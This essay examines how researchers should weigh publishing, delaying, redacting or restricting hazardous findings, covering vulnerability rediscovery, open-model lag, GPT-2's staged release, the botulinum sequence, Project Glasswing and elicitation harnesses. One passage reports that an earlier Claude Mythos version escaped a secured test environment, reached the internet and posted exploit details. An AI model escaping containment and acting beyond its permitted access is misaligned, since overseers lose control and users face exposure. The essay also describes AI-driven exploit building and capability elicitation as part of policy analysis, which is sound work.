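Rediscoveries can also come in clusters. The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL for about two years before a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other. A researcher who had extrapolated from those two years would have expected a much longer gap between the two discoveries.

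AI has sped up the search for software flaws since 2017. According to Anthropic, its model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, Firefox's maker, rated 14 of them as highly severe, equal to almost a fifth of all the severe flaws it fixed in 2025. Attackers and defenders can now use the same few models, which may tend to notice the same flaws. Faster search alone would not necessarily lead both sides to the same flaws, because a large program may contain far more than either side finds. The rates from 2017 describe how long flaws stayed hidden from people, so it would be optimistic to plan on them now.

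### How far open AI models lag behind

AI research has no comparable record of withheld methods, so estimates usually rely on how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, which companies run on their own servers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January.

Epoch AI combined the results of many tests into a single index to estimate how far open models lag behind the leading model. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better than the best open model available that day. This test is lenient, since an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of resampled versions of the data. If the open model must score higher outright, the estimated lag rises to six months.

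The true gap may be wider still. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

Estimates for computer attacks are more relevant to decisions about this kind of secrecy. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months before it. In simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

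The narrowing may not continue. AISI says it cannot predict from its result whether open developers will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on its own cyber index.

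These figures are only a rough guide to how long one method would stay secret. A lag between models measures how long the same level of ability takes to reappear, and developers may reach that level by another route, such as using more computing power. The method could then stay secret after the secrecy has stopped protecting anyone. Conversely, an open developer could find the method long before it could afford to train a model that shows the method's full effect.

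The lag is also an average. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, but only four months to release a capable reasoning model after the first ones appeared. The lag starts on the day the closed model appears, and the company may have been using the method privately for months by then.

That same day, competitors learn that the ability is achievable, and they can often study the model's answers. The lag therefore resembles the time outsiders take to work out a method when they know it exists but don't know the details. They could take much longer to discover a method that nobody outside the laboratory has heard of.

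### How hints and leaks shorten the delay

An existence proof shortens the delay by removing the risk that the search will fail. Laboratory managers who think an idea has a one in ten chance of working may let one person try it for a month. If they learn that a competitor has made the idea work, they can justify assigning ten people to it for a year.

After the destruction of Hiroshima in August 1945, every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible. That autumn, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn how the bomb worked and to publish what they learned. According to *A tale of openness and secrecy*, a 2012 article in *Physics Today*, they started from an official report and used their own knowledge to extrapolate from it where they could. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949, even with a spy inside the bomb project, so former members of the project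 were exaggerating when they argued at the time that there was "no secret to be kept".

A visible redaction can help a searcher too, because it shows which part of the work the authors considered dangerous, and the surrounding text narrows down what the missing part could be. Even a mention of secrecy may help. In January 1939 Szilard learned of a telegram saying that Joliot's experiments were secret and concluded that Joliot must be working on fission. Weart thinks Szilard probably misread the telegram, but his conclusion about Joliot was correct.

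Software fixes help show how much a searcher can recover from such a clue. Vendors usually don't describe the flaws they fix in detail, but anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. Anthropic reports that this work used to depend on scarce experts. Its Claude Mythos Preview model built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. Given 21 fixes to Windows, whose source code is not public, it also built 8 exploits that took full control of the system. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, which anyone can run privately, could build exploits from Firefox fixes that developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It succeeded for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

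Filling the gaps in a redacted paper should usually take longer than working out a vulnerability from a software fix. The fix contains the complete correction, and an attacker can check a guess in seconds, while a reader of a redacted biology paper may need weeks in a laboratory to test each guess. AI methods fall somewhere between, and those that need little computing are closer to software. If a reader can test a guess about a missing setting overnight on a rented processor, leaving that setting out causes little delay.

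Leaks shorten the delay independently of rediscovery, and the two risks add up. Suppose other people would rediscover a finding after four months on average, and it would leak after twelve. The monthly rates are then 1/4 and 1/12, which total 1/3, so attackers would get it after three months on average.

Every additional person who knows the secret adds to the leak rate. In the collection that Ablon and Bogart studied, exploits bought from outsiders lasted 1.4 years on average, compared with 6.9 years for the collection as a whole. The sellers may have talked or sold the same exploit twice, but they may also have sold flaws that were easier to find. Secrets can also be stolen. A group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency that relied on five serious flaws. Herr and colleagues note that another party had already found only one of the five.

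The owner of a secret may not notice that it has leaked. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb, passed information about it to the Soviet Union for years. Williams, in *The Fuchs Case*, dates the discovery of Fuchs's spying to 1949. Until then, the officials guarding the secret were counting on a delay that had already ended.

### A simple model of the delay

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are assumptions. Suppose that a finding does harm at a steady rate from the month when attackers have it until the month when defences are ready, which we can call D. If the authors publish today and the defences take just as long, people are exposed for D months. If the authors withhold the finding, attackers get it after a random delay with an average of m months, and the chance of this is the same every month. On average, withholding then removes this many months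 of exposure:

m × (1 − e^(−D/m))

Suppose the defences are ready after a year, so D is 12 months. If m is 4 months, about the lag that Epoch AI found between open and closed models, withholding removes 3.8 months of exposure and leaves 8.2. If m is 36 months, it removes 10.2 and leaves 1.8.

Publication exposes people from today until the defences are ready, so it is the better choice only if it helps defenders finish before month 8.2 in the first case, or before month 1.8 in the second. Finishing a year's work four months early is plausible for some software defences, but finishing more than ten months early would be remarkable.

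Researchers could also use managed access, telling only the people who can build the defences. For the finding with a rediscovery time of four months, suppose that managed access and open publication would each bring the defences forward to month 8, but that leaks under managed access would reduce the average delay to three months.

| Option | Average time until attackers have the finding | Defences ready | Average exposure |
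|---|---|---|---|
| Tell nobody | 4 months | Month 12 | 8.2 months |
| Publish openly | None | Month 8 | 8 months |
| Tell only defenders | 3 months | Month 8 | 5.2 months |

Telling only defenders is clearly best here, while silence and publication are almost equal. A small change in the rediscovery time would reverse the order of those two. If m were 5 instead of 4, silence would leave 7.5 months of exposure, and publication would be the worst option.

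The result in the last row depends mainly on the assumption that a small group of defenders can finish as quickly as everyone working in the open. If publication attracted enough extra help to finish the defences by month 5, it would leave 5 months of exposure and become the best option. If the small group needed until month 11, telling it would leave 8.1 months, slightly worse than publishing. If the group did nothing useful and the defences still took a year, the exposure would be 9.1 months, longer than if the authors had told nobody.

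Leaks matter less when rediscovery is fast. Even if the finding leaked from the defenders immediately, people would be exposed only for the eight months until the defences were ready, the same as under open publication. But for a finding that would otherwise stay secret for an average of 36 months, the same leak rate of one in twelve months reduces the average delay to 9 months. Telling defenders then leaves people exposed for an average of 2.7 months, compared with 1.8 if nobody is told. Leaks of a long-lived secret can therefore add more exposure than faster defences remove, provided that somebody who already knows the secret can have defences ready within a year.

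In the model, a month of exposure also does the same harm however attackers got the finding. But publication gives it to everybody at once, while rediscovery may give it to a single group. If a month of exposure after rediscovery or a leak did half as much harm, silence would do as much harm as 4.1 months of full exposure and telling defenders as much as 2.6 months, compared with 8 months for publication. Secret use could also do more harm than public use, because an attacker whose method nobody knows about may do more damage before anyone recognises it. If a month of secret use did more than about 1.5 times the harm of a month of public use, publication would do less harm than telling defenders.

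The assumption that rediscovery is equally likely every month makes little difference in this example. If attackers were certain to find the secret exactly four months from now, silence would leave 8 months of exposure instead of 8.2. The assumption matters more when the authors have specific information, such as a conference programme listing a rival's talk on the same subject next month.

### What the delay is worth

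All of these calculations depend on somebody starting to build the defences today. If nobody does, most of the benefit of withholding disappears. Suppose the defences take eight months to build and defenders begin only when they learn of the finding. If the authors publish now, people are exposed for the next eight months. If they say nothing and another group publishes the finding next spring, the eight months of exposure start then. The authors have postponed the harm without reducing it, unless general progress has meanwhile made the defences easier to build. If the other group is hostile and keeps the finding secret, defenders start later still and people are exposed for longer.

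AISI similarly describes the lag between closed and open models as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can prepare before others get the same abilities without safeguards. Some defenders have used the lag this way. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), for example, describes how the company used an advanced closed model to find and fix flaws in its browser. Mozilla credits the results to both stronger models and better techniques for directing them, which its engineers needed time to develop.

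A delay also has to be long enough for the defence it is meant to support. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced that it would postpone the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company planned to use the time to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access. Two weeks can be enough to find many flaws, as the earlier work on Firefox showed, but it is a short time for protecting users. Mozilla normally keeps the details of a flaw private for several months after delivering the fix, because some users are slow to install it. Even a partner that found a serious flaw on the first day would have had less than two weeks to report it, wait for a fix and get the fix onto users' machines.

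## Choosing what to release, when and to whom

A researcher who has estimated the hazard, the benefit and the likely delay must then choose how to release the finding. Her options, from most to least open, are to publish in full, delay publication until a stated condition holds, release the finding in stages, redact it, offer managed access, warn the public without giving the method, privately notify a government or an affected party, or say nothing. She can also combine these options for different parts of a finding, for example by publishing the measurements, giving the code to 20 laboratories and keeping the trained model to herself.

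### Publishing in full, now or later

Full publication lets anyone check the finding or build on it, and nobody has to decide who deserves to read it. The only protection it offers against misuse is whatever defences readers develop. Because publication cannot be undone, the authors first need an opinion from someone who gains nothing from the paper.

Authors can delay publishing the full paper, for example until a vendor has fixed a software flaw. Unlike redaction, this hides the proof that something can be done as well as the method for doing it. But other researchers have to wait for the benefits, and the delay achieves little if a rival publishes first or nobody is working on a defence. Before the delay starts, the authors need a condition for ending it that an outsider could check, and a person responsible for checking it.

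Authors may also fear losing credit for the discovery. They can protect their claim with a cryptographic commitment, made by running the finished manuscript through a standard function that turns it into a short string of characters and publishing only the string. When the paper appears, anyone can run it through the same function and check that the strings match, which shows that the text existed when the string was published. Nobody can work back from the string to the text, but a reader could test guesses against the string if the text were very short, so authors should add a long random number to the text before computing the string. A commitment gives authors the proof of priority that Szilard's group sought from journals in 1939, without needing an editor, but rivals also learn that the authors are holding something back.

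### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release suits a finding that has weaker and stronger versions, or parts that are fairly safe separately. The authors can stop if an early release turns out to be more dangerous than they expected. In the meantime, other researchers have only the weaker version or the early parts to work with, and the authors have to watch how people use what has been released and keep the rest secure.

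OpenAI released GPT-2, a text generator it feared people would use for fake news, in stages. In February 2019 it published a paper and the smallest version of the model, with 124 million parameters compared with the full model's 1.5 billion. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), OpenAI began to call this a staged release only in May, when it revised its original decision to withhold the model. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

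Between the stages, OpenAI let four research groups study the larger models under a legal agreement. It also published the agreement so that other developers could reuse it. A group at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the model's text was. Another, at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. The other two groups studied bias and ways to detect machine-written text.

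By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Most kept their versions private, but two master's students at Brown University released theirs. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that they had no previous experience with language models and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from another laboratory. Because OpenAI had described its training data only briefly, they collected their own from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading that dataset nearly 500,000 times a month.

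Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, also replicated the full model and announced plans to release it in defiance of OpenAI. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, counts his decision among several signs that OpenAI was influencing the field. Hugging Face limited the release of a chatbot, and Grover's developers held back their largest version. But everyone else's restraint gave little protection once the Brown students had released their replica.

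When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, but acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat. It also said the full model's text was only slightly more credible than the previous version's. Cornell's average credibility scores were 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. Judging by these scores, releasing the 774-million version in August increased the credibility of the available text much more than releasing the full model did in November. Yet in August OpenAI had said that the research so far made it generally more cautious about releasing language models. It had also said that a partner's findings or malicious use could change its plans, but it didn't say how much misuse would make it stop.

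Critics disagreed about what OpenAI should have done instead. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models were the best tools for detecting text they had generated. OpenAI's stated reason for releasing the full model, to help people detect GPT-2's output, partly supports him. Hugh Zhang argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI* that if the company thought a short delay was necessary, it should commit to a release date. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that staged release was not particularly useful for work so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent.

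Huyen was probably right. The lack of known misuse doesn't show that staging helped, because we would expect the same if GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing. By the autumn, other developers had released larger language models, and OpenAI said it was keeping to its schedule to give the field a complete test case of staged release. A staged release meant to prevent misuse should let the developer skip the remaining stages once an equivalent model is public.

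Staging can also fail much faster. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, and somebody leaked the weights 12 days later. The paper notes that stages have no standard length and that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

Developers also need testers who are free to criticise. A tester who reports something embarrassing may fear losing early access to the next model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access, instead of the developer.

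### Redacting a paper until a defence exists

Redacting a paper can warn people about a danger while making the work harder to reproduce, but other scientists can't fully check the paper, and skilled readers may fill the gaps. Redaction also requires a way to send the missing details to people who can use them for defence, which the American government didn't have for the H5N1 papers. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, add a legal reason why that redaction failed. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the results of fundamental research in the United States must be either open or classified, unless officials use export controls. Authors and journals can still agree among themselves to leave something out, as they did with the botulinum toxin in 2013.

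Stephen Arnon and his colleagues at the California Department of Public Health had found the toxin in a sample from a sick baby. They believed it was untreatable and that anyone with the genetic sequence could easily produce it using standard techniques. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* planned to publish the withheld sequence once somebody had developed an antitoxin, according to the health reporter Helen Branswell.

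But other laboratories needed the bacterium to test whether an antitoxin worked, and Arnon had it. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) draws on internal emails to describe the government's efforts to get it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, first asked for the strain in 2011. Officials from several agencies asked again at a meeting in May 2012. That September, an official at the National Institutes of Health told Arnon that he was ready to "declare defeat". The CDC received the strain in January 2014.

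Meanwhile, laboratories elsewhere could not recognise a patient poisoned by the new toxin. Andreas Rummel, a researcher in Hannover, told NPR that even part of the sequence would have helped with diagnosis, and he doubted that the full sequence would be enough to make a weapon. Secrecy also burdened Arnon's team. He worried that somebody might demand the sequence under California's public records law or that hackers might steal it, so the team deleted sensitive emails and kept the sequence off its hard drives.

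Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence in another journal in December 2014, eleven months after the CDC received the strain. The release was not prompted by the original journal deciding that its condition had been met. At the time there was apparently no published evidence that existing antitoxins worked, according to CIDRAP, but the scientists knew of encouraging preliminary results from the CDC. A week later Connecticut Public's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported that the antitoxin in the national stockpile neutralised the toxin in mice. The CDC team published its full results in June 2015. The team's leader guessed that Arnon's group had tested an older, weaker antitoxin.

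More than a year after the sequence became public, the toxin's discoverers still considered the defence against it inadequate. Fan, Barash and colleagues (2016) reported in *Immunological Characterization and Neutralizing Ability of Monoclonal Antibodies* that existing antitoxins neutralised the toxin only at a ratio of at least 1,190 to 1, and argued for safer and more potent ones. The journal's condition couldn't settle whether the defence was adequate, because it did not say how well an antitoxin had to work or who would judge. Strictly speaking, the condition was also never met, because it covered only the development of a new antitoxin.

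Outsiders couldn't even tell who had wanted the secrecy. The journal's editorial implied that the American government had reviewed and approved the manuscripts. A health official replied in a letter to the journal, *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (Korch, 2014), that the government had neither seen the manuscripts nor recommended withholding the sequence. The California department, which had told reporters the opposite, apologised for the error. Anyone who restricts a finding should record who made the decision and why, so that others know whom to ask to reverse it.

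One of the journal's reviewers suggested waiting a year or two and then publishing everything. Fouchier, who had been through a similar dispute himself, also asked why the authors couldn't wait. But the editors felt obliged to tell other scientists about the toxin promptly. Paul Keim, the former chair of the US biosecurity board, approved of redacting the sequence but thought that Arnon's team should have shared the strain sooner and sent the sequence to qualified laboratories in confidence. Keim's proposal seems the best of these. It would have kept the sequence from the public just as well, and the laboratories might have discovered a year or more earlier that the toxin was treatable.

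### Giving the details to vetted people

Managed access keeps out people with no plausible reason to apply, but it is less effective against theft or an approved user who turns out to be dishonest. Legitimate users lose time applying, and somebody has to pay for vetting, secure storage and enforcement, ideally before the first hazardous finding is made.

A Microsoft-led team faced this problem in 2025 when it studied how companies that make DNA screen their orders. The companies check what customers request to keep them from buying, for example, the gene for a dangerous toxin. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* that October, describes DNA synthesis as a choke point in work on AI-designed proteins, because a design remains a computer file until somebody makes the DNA for it. The researchers used openly available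 AI design tools to rewrite the sequences of dangerous proteins, then tested whether the screening would still catch them.

A list of the rewritten sequences that got through screening would help an attacker choose what to order, but it would also help a screening company correct its software. The researchers therefore published the paper but placed the sensitive data and methods under managed access through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. Keim had made a similar proposal after the botulinum dispute, that a third party with no competing interests could handle such data. Arnon had decided for himself who could have his strain, and some of those asking for it were other botulinum researchers.

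Data held by an outside custodian still need good access terms. If only academics with a publication record can apply, a small screening company that needs the data may be excluded. The people judging applications have to know enough biology to tell whether a stated purpose makes sense, and shouldn't be working on a rival project. The custodian also needs funding for as long as the restriction lasts, and a successor in case it closes. Otherwise the data may be lost, or end up with people who never agreed to protect them.

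Some developers restrict biological data by leaving them out of the training of AI models. Evo 2's developers trained the model on DNA from across the living world but left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Outsiders can partly reverse such an exclusion by training the model further on the missing data. The exclusion also makes the model less useful to people studying those viruses for good reasons.

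In February 2026 a group of researchers proposed in *Science* to control access to biological data. They would sort datasets into five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on laboratory safety levels, according to how much the data could help someone do harm. This should work best for new measurements, which a laboratory can classify before sharing them, but it can do much less about viral genomes that have been in public databases for decades.

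*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper from the security organisation NTI, covers access to the models. Many of these models come from university laboratories, which have little reason to run an access scheme. A research group can post its code once and do no further work on it, but it would have to maintain a managed service for years, and academic committees give more credit for open-source tools.

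### Giving defenders a head start

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It set up Project Glasswing to let defenders use the model first. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations received access so they could check important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and donated $4 million to groups working on open-source security.

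Anthropic had more evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. In one test using flaws in the Firefox browser, its previous model produced working attack code twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it benefits when people think its models are powerful. But Mint, an Indian newspaper, considered the threat credible because large software companies were participating, including Google, a competitor of Anthropic.

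Glasswing's partners could also do more with their early access than GPT-2's partners could. The Cornell group could measure how convincing GPT-2's text was, but couldn't make readers less likely to believe it. Apple can use Mythos Preview to find flaws in its own software, then fix them and send the fixes to its customers.

Anthropic had to restrict details of the flaws as well as the model. It said the model had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It publicly described a few, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. By publishing the total, Anthropic revealed that the flaws existed without revealing how to exploit them. Details of an individual flaw are usually withheld until most users have the fix.

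Anthropic set a different condition for releasing the model. It planned to introduce new safeguards with a less dangerous Opus model and improve them there before making models as capable as Mythos Preview widely available. Security professionals could apply for an exemption if the safeguards obstructed their work. Anthropic could meet this condition while many of the flaws remained unfixed. It would be safer to require progress on fixing the flaws too, for example by waiting until partners had fixed a stated share of the severe ones.

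Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos Preview, but vetting users could not have prevented a disclosure by the model itself. During internal use, an earlier version escaped from a secured test environment, reached the internet and was the first to disclose its exploit, posting details on public websites.

The head start was also temporary. Mint expected rivals to develop similar abilities eventually, and worried most about developers who release their models openly. By August, Z.ai was preparing to release GLM-5.3. In the meantime, defenders left out of Glasswing had to use weaker tools. Even the partners would later have to pay about five times the price of Anthropic's Opus model, which could be too much for volunteers who maintain widely used software.

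### Warnings, private notice and silence

Warning the public without releasing the method helps when people can protect themselves without knowing how an attack works. In his criticism of OpenAI, Zhang argued that it should release GPT-2, and he used Photoshop as an example. Edited photographs fool fewer people now, he said, because everyone knows that photographs can be edited. His example supports a public warning at least as well, since people can learn to distrust a text without downloading the model that generated it.

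Because readers can't check a warning, issuing one makes researchers somewhat less credible. It can also be an attention hazard. If people can do nothing to protect themselves, the warning mostly alarms them and helps attackers. Researchers should therefore have specific advice ready, and an independent expert who has seen the evidence and can vouch for it.

Private notice goes only to those who can act on the finding, such as a software vendor or a health agency. This keeps the finding from almost everyone else, but the public has to trust the recipient to act. Arnon told federal agencies about his toxin, but they couldn't test their antitoxins without the strain. A useful notice includes whatever the recipient needs to start work and a date by which the finder expects a reply.

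Governments may have reasons not to fix a problem. As Mint points out, the American government has long kept software flaws secret to use against its adversaries, including flaws in American software that people use abroad. Someone who reports a flaw only to a government may therefore be helping an attacker, so it is usually better to tell the vendor too.

If a group publishes nothing, the whole finding, including its existence, stays secret until somebody rediscovers or leaks it. But nobody outside the group can check the finding, prepare a defence or notice if the group is staying silent for commercial reasons. The group can also forget the danger if the only person who understood it changes jobs. The group should keep a secure copy of the finding with a written account of the hazard, and name someone to review it on a fixed date.

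### Matching the release to the finding

The table combines the earlier estimates into a first choice. The review periods are suggestions and should be shorter in fast-moving fields.

| Hazard that publication would add | Who could use the finding for defence | How long it would stay secret | Form of release | Review date | Condition for lifting the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Anyone | Any length of time | Full publication | None | None |
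| Serious until a defence is ready | People already working on the defence | Longer than the defence will take | Delay, then full publication | The day the defence is due | An outside test shows that the defence works |
| Uncertain, and greater for stronger versions | Many outside researchers | Several months | Staged release | Before each stage | Misuse stays below a level set in advance, or an equivalent version is already public |
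| Serious, but confined to certain details | A known group of laboratories | Years | Redaction, with managed access to the details | Every six months | An independent laboratory shows that a defence works, or the details become public elsewhere |
| Serious for a whole model or dataset | Many organisations that somebody can vet | Several months | Managed access | Every three months | Safeguards pass an outside test, and defenders have fixed a stated share of the problems |
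| Serious, though people can protect themselves without the method | The general public | Months or years | Public warning | After six months | Most people at risk have taken the advice |
| Serious, with one party able to fix it | A vendor or an agency | Longer than the fix will take | Private notice | After 90 days | The fix has reached most users |
| Extreme, with no defence in sight | Nobody yet | Years | Silence, with a secure copy | Every year | A defence becomes possible, or another group is close to the same finding |

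If a finding would stay secret for only a few weeks, the researcher should immediately tell the people who can build a defence, and prepare to publish soon afterwards if that would help other defenders. When two rows seem to fit equally well, starting with the more closed option is safer, provided that somebody will actually carry out the review.

Reviews get missed, so the decision should also specify what happens if one is. Keim suggested a sunset clause, which would require the information to be released eventually. That makes sense when the main danger is that authors will keep data from their competitors. But if a finding could cause a catastrophe, automatic release would mean that one forgotten meeting could make the details permanently public. For such a finding, the restriction should continue after a missed review, and the decision should pass to somebody outside the project.

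If the fourth row had been applied to the botulinum toxin in October 2013, Arnon's team would have had to send the strain and the sequence to the CDC and a few other qualified laboratories within, say, a month. The team and the journal would have agreed to publish the sequence once an independent laboratory showed that an antitoxin neutralised the toxin at a dose doctors could safely give. They would have met in April 2014 to review the results. The scientists might still have disagreed about the dose, but they would have had data on it before the sequence became public.

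## Applying the procedure to elicitation methods and training recipes

An AI model can usually do more than its first answer to a question shows. Elicitation methods bring out more of that ability, for example by asking the model to reason in steps, giving it a web browser and a place to keep notes, or letting it try ten times. People use these methods every day for harmless work. Evaluators need strong ones to measure dangerous abilities accurately, and deciding whether to publish a method they find is difficult when it would also give a malicious user a more capable model.

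Weak elicitation methods produce falsely reassuring scores. In September 2026 ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI models on unfamiliar puzzle games, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model, and it determines which tools the model can reach and what it remembers between requests (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that preserves its reasoning between requests. The run with the higher score also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000. If the games had been simulated cyberattacks, a developer relying on the first score would have chosen safeguards for a much weaker model than the one it was releasing.

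Even a model's own developer can make this mistake. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how low scores for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, puzzled the company until it ran the games through its own software.

### How large the gains are

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure such gains on a single scale in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. If a model trained with an amount of computing C and helped by some method does as well as an unaided model trained with a larger amount C′, the method's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. For example, Toolformer, a model that had learned to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train.

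Most of the methods they reviewed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Any extra training typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. Training GPT-4 took an estimated $50 million of computing, so those percentages equal $500,000 and $5,000. A great many organisations could therefore afford to improve a model like GPT-4, though very few could afford to train it. The individual estimates are rough because the team took them from other people's papers. A large gain on one kind of task also often didn't carry over to others.

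More recent experiments measure the gains directly. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three harnesses on 139 general-assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, the choice of harness changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and it falls to 14 if they are counted as failures. The simplest harness also had different browsing tools, which may explain part of the difference. With the spoiled runs excluded, Opus depended on its harness more than Anthropic's smaller models did on the harder tasks, although Starace had predicted that the most capable models would depend on it least. He also cites an earlier result in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33 percent of a set of programming problems with little elicitation and 62.2 percent with a lot.

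Sometimes a larger token budget is enough to raise a model's score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, let models work for much longer than usual and submit unlimited answers. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on difficult mathematics, though the test had only 12 problems. A larger budget added a similar amount on a broad test of expert knowledge, but less than half a point on one set of programming tasks and on medical questions. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so even that limit was too low to measure their full ability.

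On the test of expert knowledge, repeated attempts added 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and 9 when they weren't. Attackers often get this feedback automatically, because they can see whether an attempt to break into a computer worked. McFadyen and colleagues ran the hacking exercises only with feedback, so they couldn't measure how much it helped in those exercises.

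### Why a published method reaches models already released

An elicitation method can improve models that people already have, while a better training recipe improves only future models. Strands Agents, which publishes open-source software for building AI agents, reports that its harness raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 5 on the ARC puzzle games from 30.16 to 99.95 percent. This is the developer's own figure, and solving puzzles is different from carrying out attacks. But Opus 5 was already on sale and needed no retraining, and anyone can download the harness.

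Anthropic hosts Opus 5, so the company could still respond if somebody published a method for bringing out a dangerous ability. With a downloadable model, the method would work on every existing copy the day it appeared, and nobody could recall those copies.

Strong closed models can also help people get more out of weaker ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), capable models wrote harnesses for weaker models on tasks such as working out what one character believes about another's beliefs. Across 72 runs, the harnesses brought the weaker models closer to the level of much stronger ones, although the gains were smaller for more capable target models. Someone with brief access to a strong model might use it to build a harness, then run that harness privately on a weaker model for as long as they liked.

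A method that works on one model may do little for another. In Starace's experiment, the multi-agent harness beat the simple one on harder tasks only for Anthropic's models, and the choice of harness changed GPT-5.5's score by just 6 points. Authors who have tested a method only on their own company's model therefore don't know how dangerous it would be to publish. They need to test it on the best downloadable models first.

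Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers keep a safety buffer by applying protections before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous, to allow for later improvements. This is reasonable for a hosted model, since the developer can revise the buffer whenever a new method appears. For a downloadable model, the buffer has to cover every method that anyone will publish while people still use the copies, and nobody knows how large it would need to be. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually scored higher when given large budgets, so a buffer based on last year's gains may be too small.

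### What each part of an evaluation report gives away

An evaluator who finds a dangerous ability can warn people about it without explaining how to bring it out. Different parts of an evaluation report are useful to different readers.

| Part of the report | What a policymaker gets | What a fellow evaluator gets | What an attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model (who might do what harm, and by which steps) | The meaning of the score | A way to test for the same danger | Little if it is general, but a list of targets if it ranks weak points |
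| Score | A reason to act or not | A figure to compare with their own | A hint about which model to use |
| Task set | Very little | The means to repeat the test | Practice problems, and sometimes hazardous answers |
| Elicitation method | Very little, beyond how strong it was | An equally strong test of other models | The ability itself, on any model where the method works |
| Transcripts | An example or two | Evidence that the model really did the work | Worked solutions, and often the method too |

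Policymakers mainly need the threat model, the score and some idea of how hard the evaluators tried. The evaluators can describe their effort by reporting the money and staff time they spent, the number of attempts, whether they switched off the model's filters, and how much their method improved on a plain prompt. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores at a range of computing budgets, which would show a policymaker whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. An attacker would also learn that using more computing power helps, but not how to build the harness.

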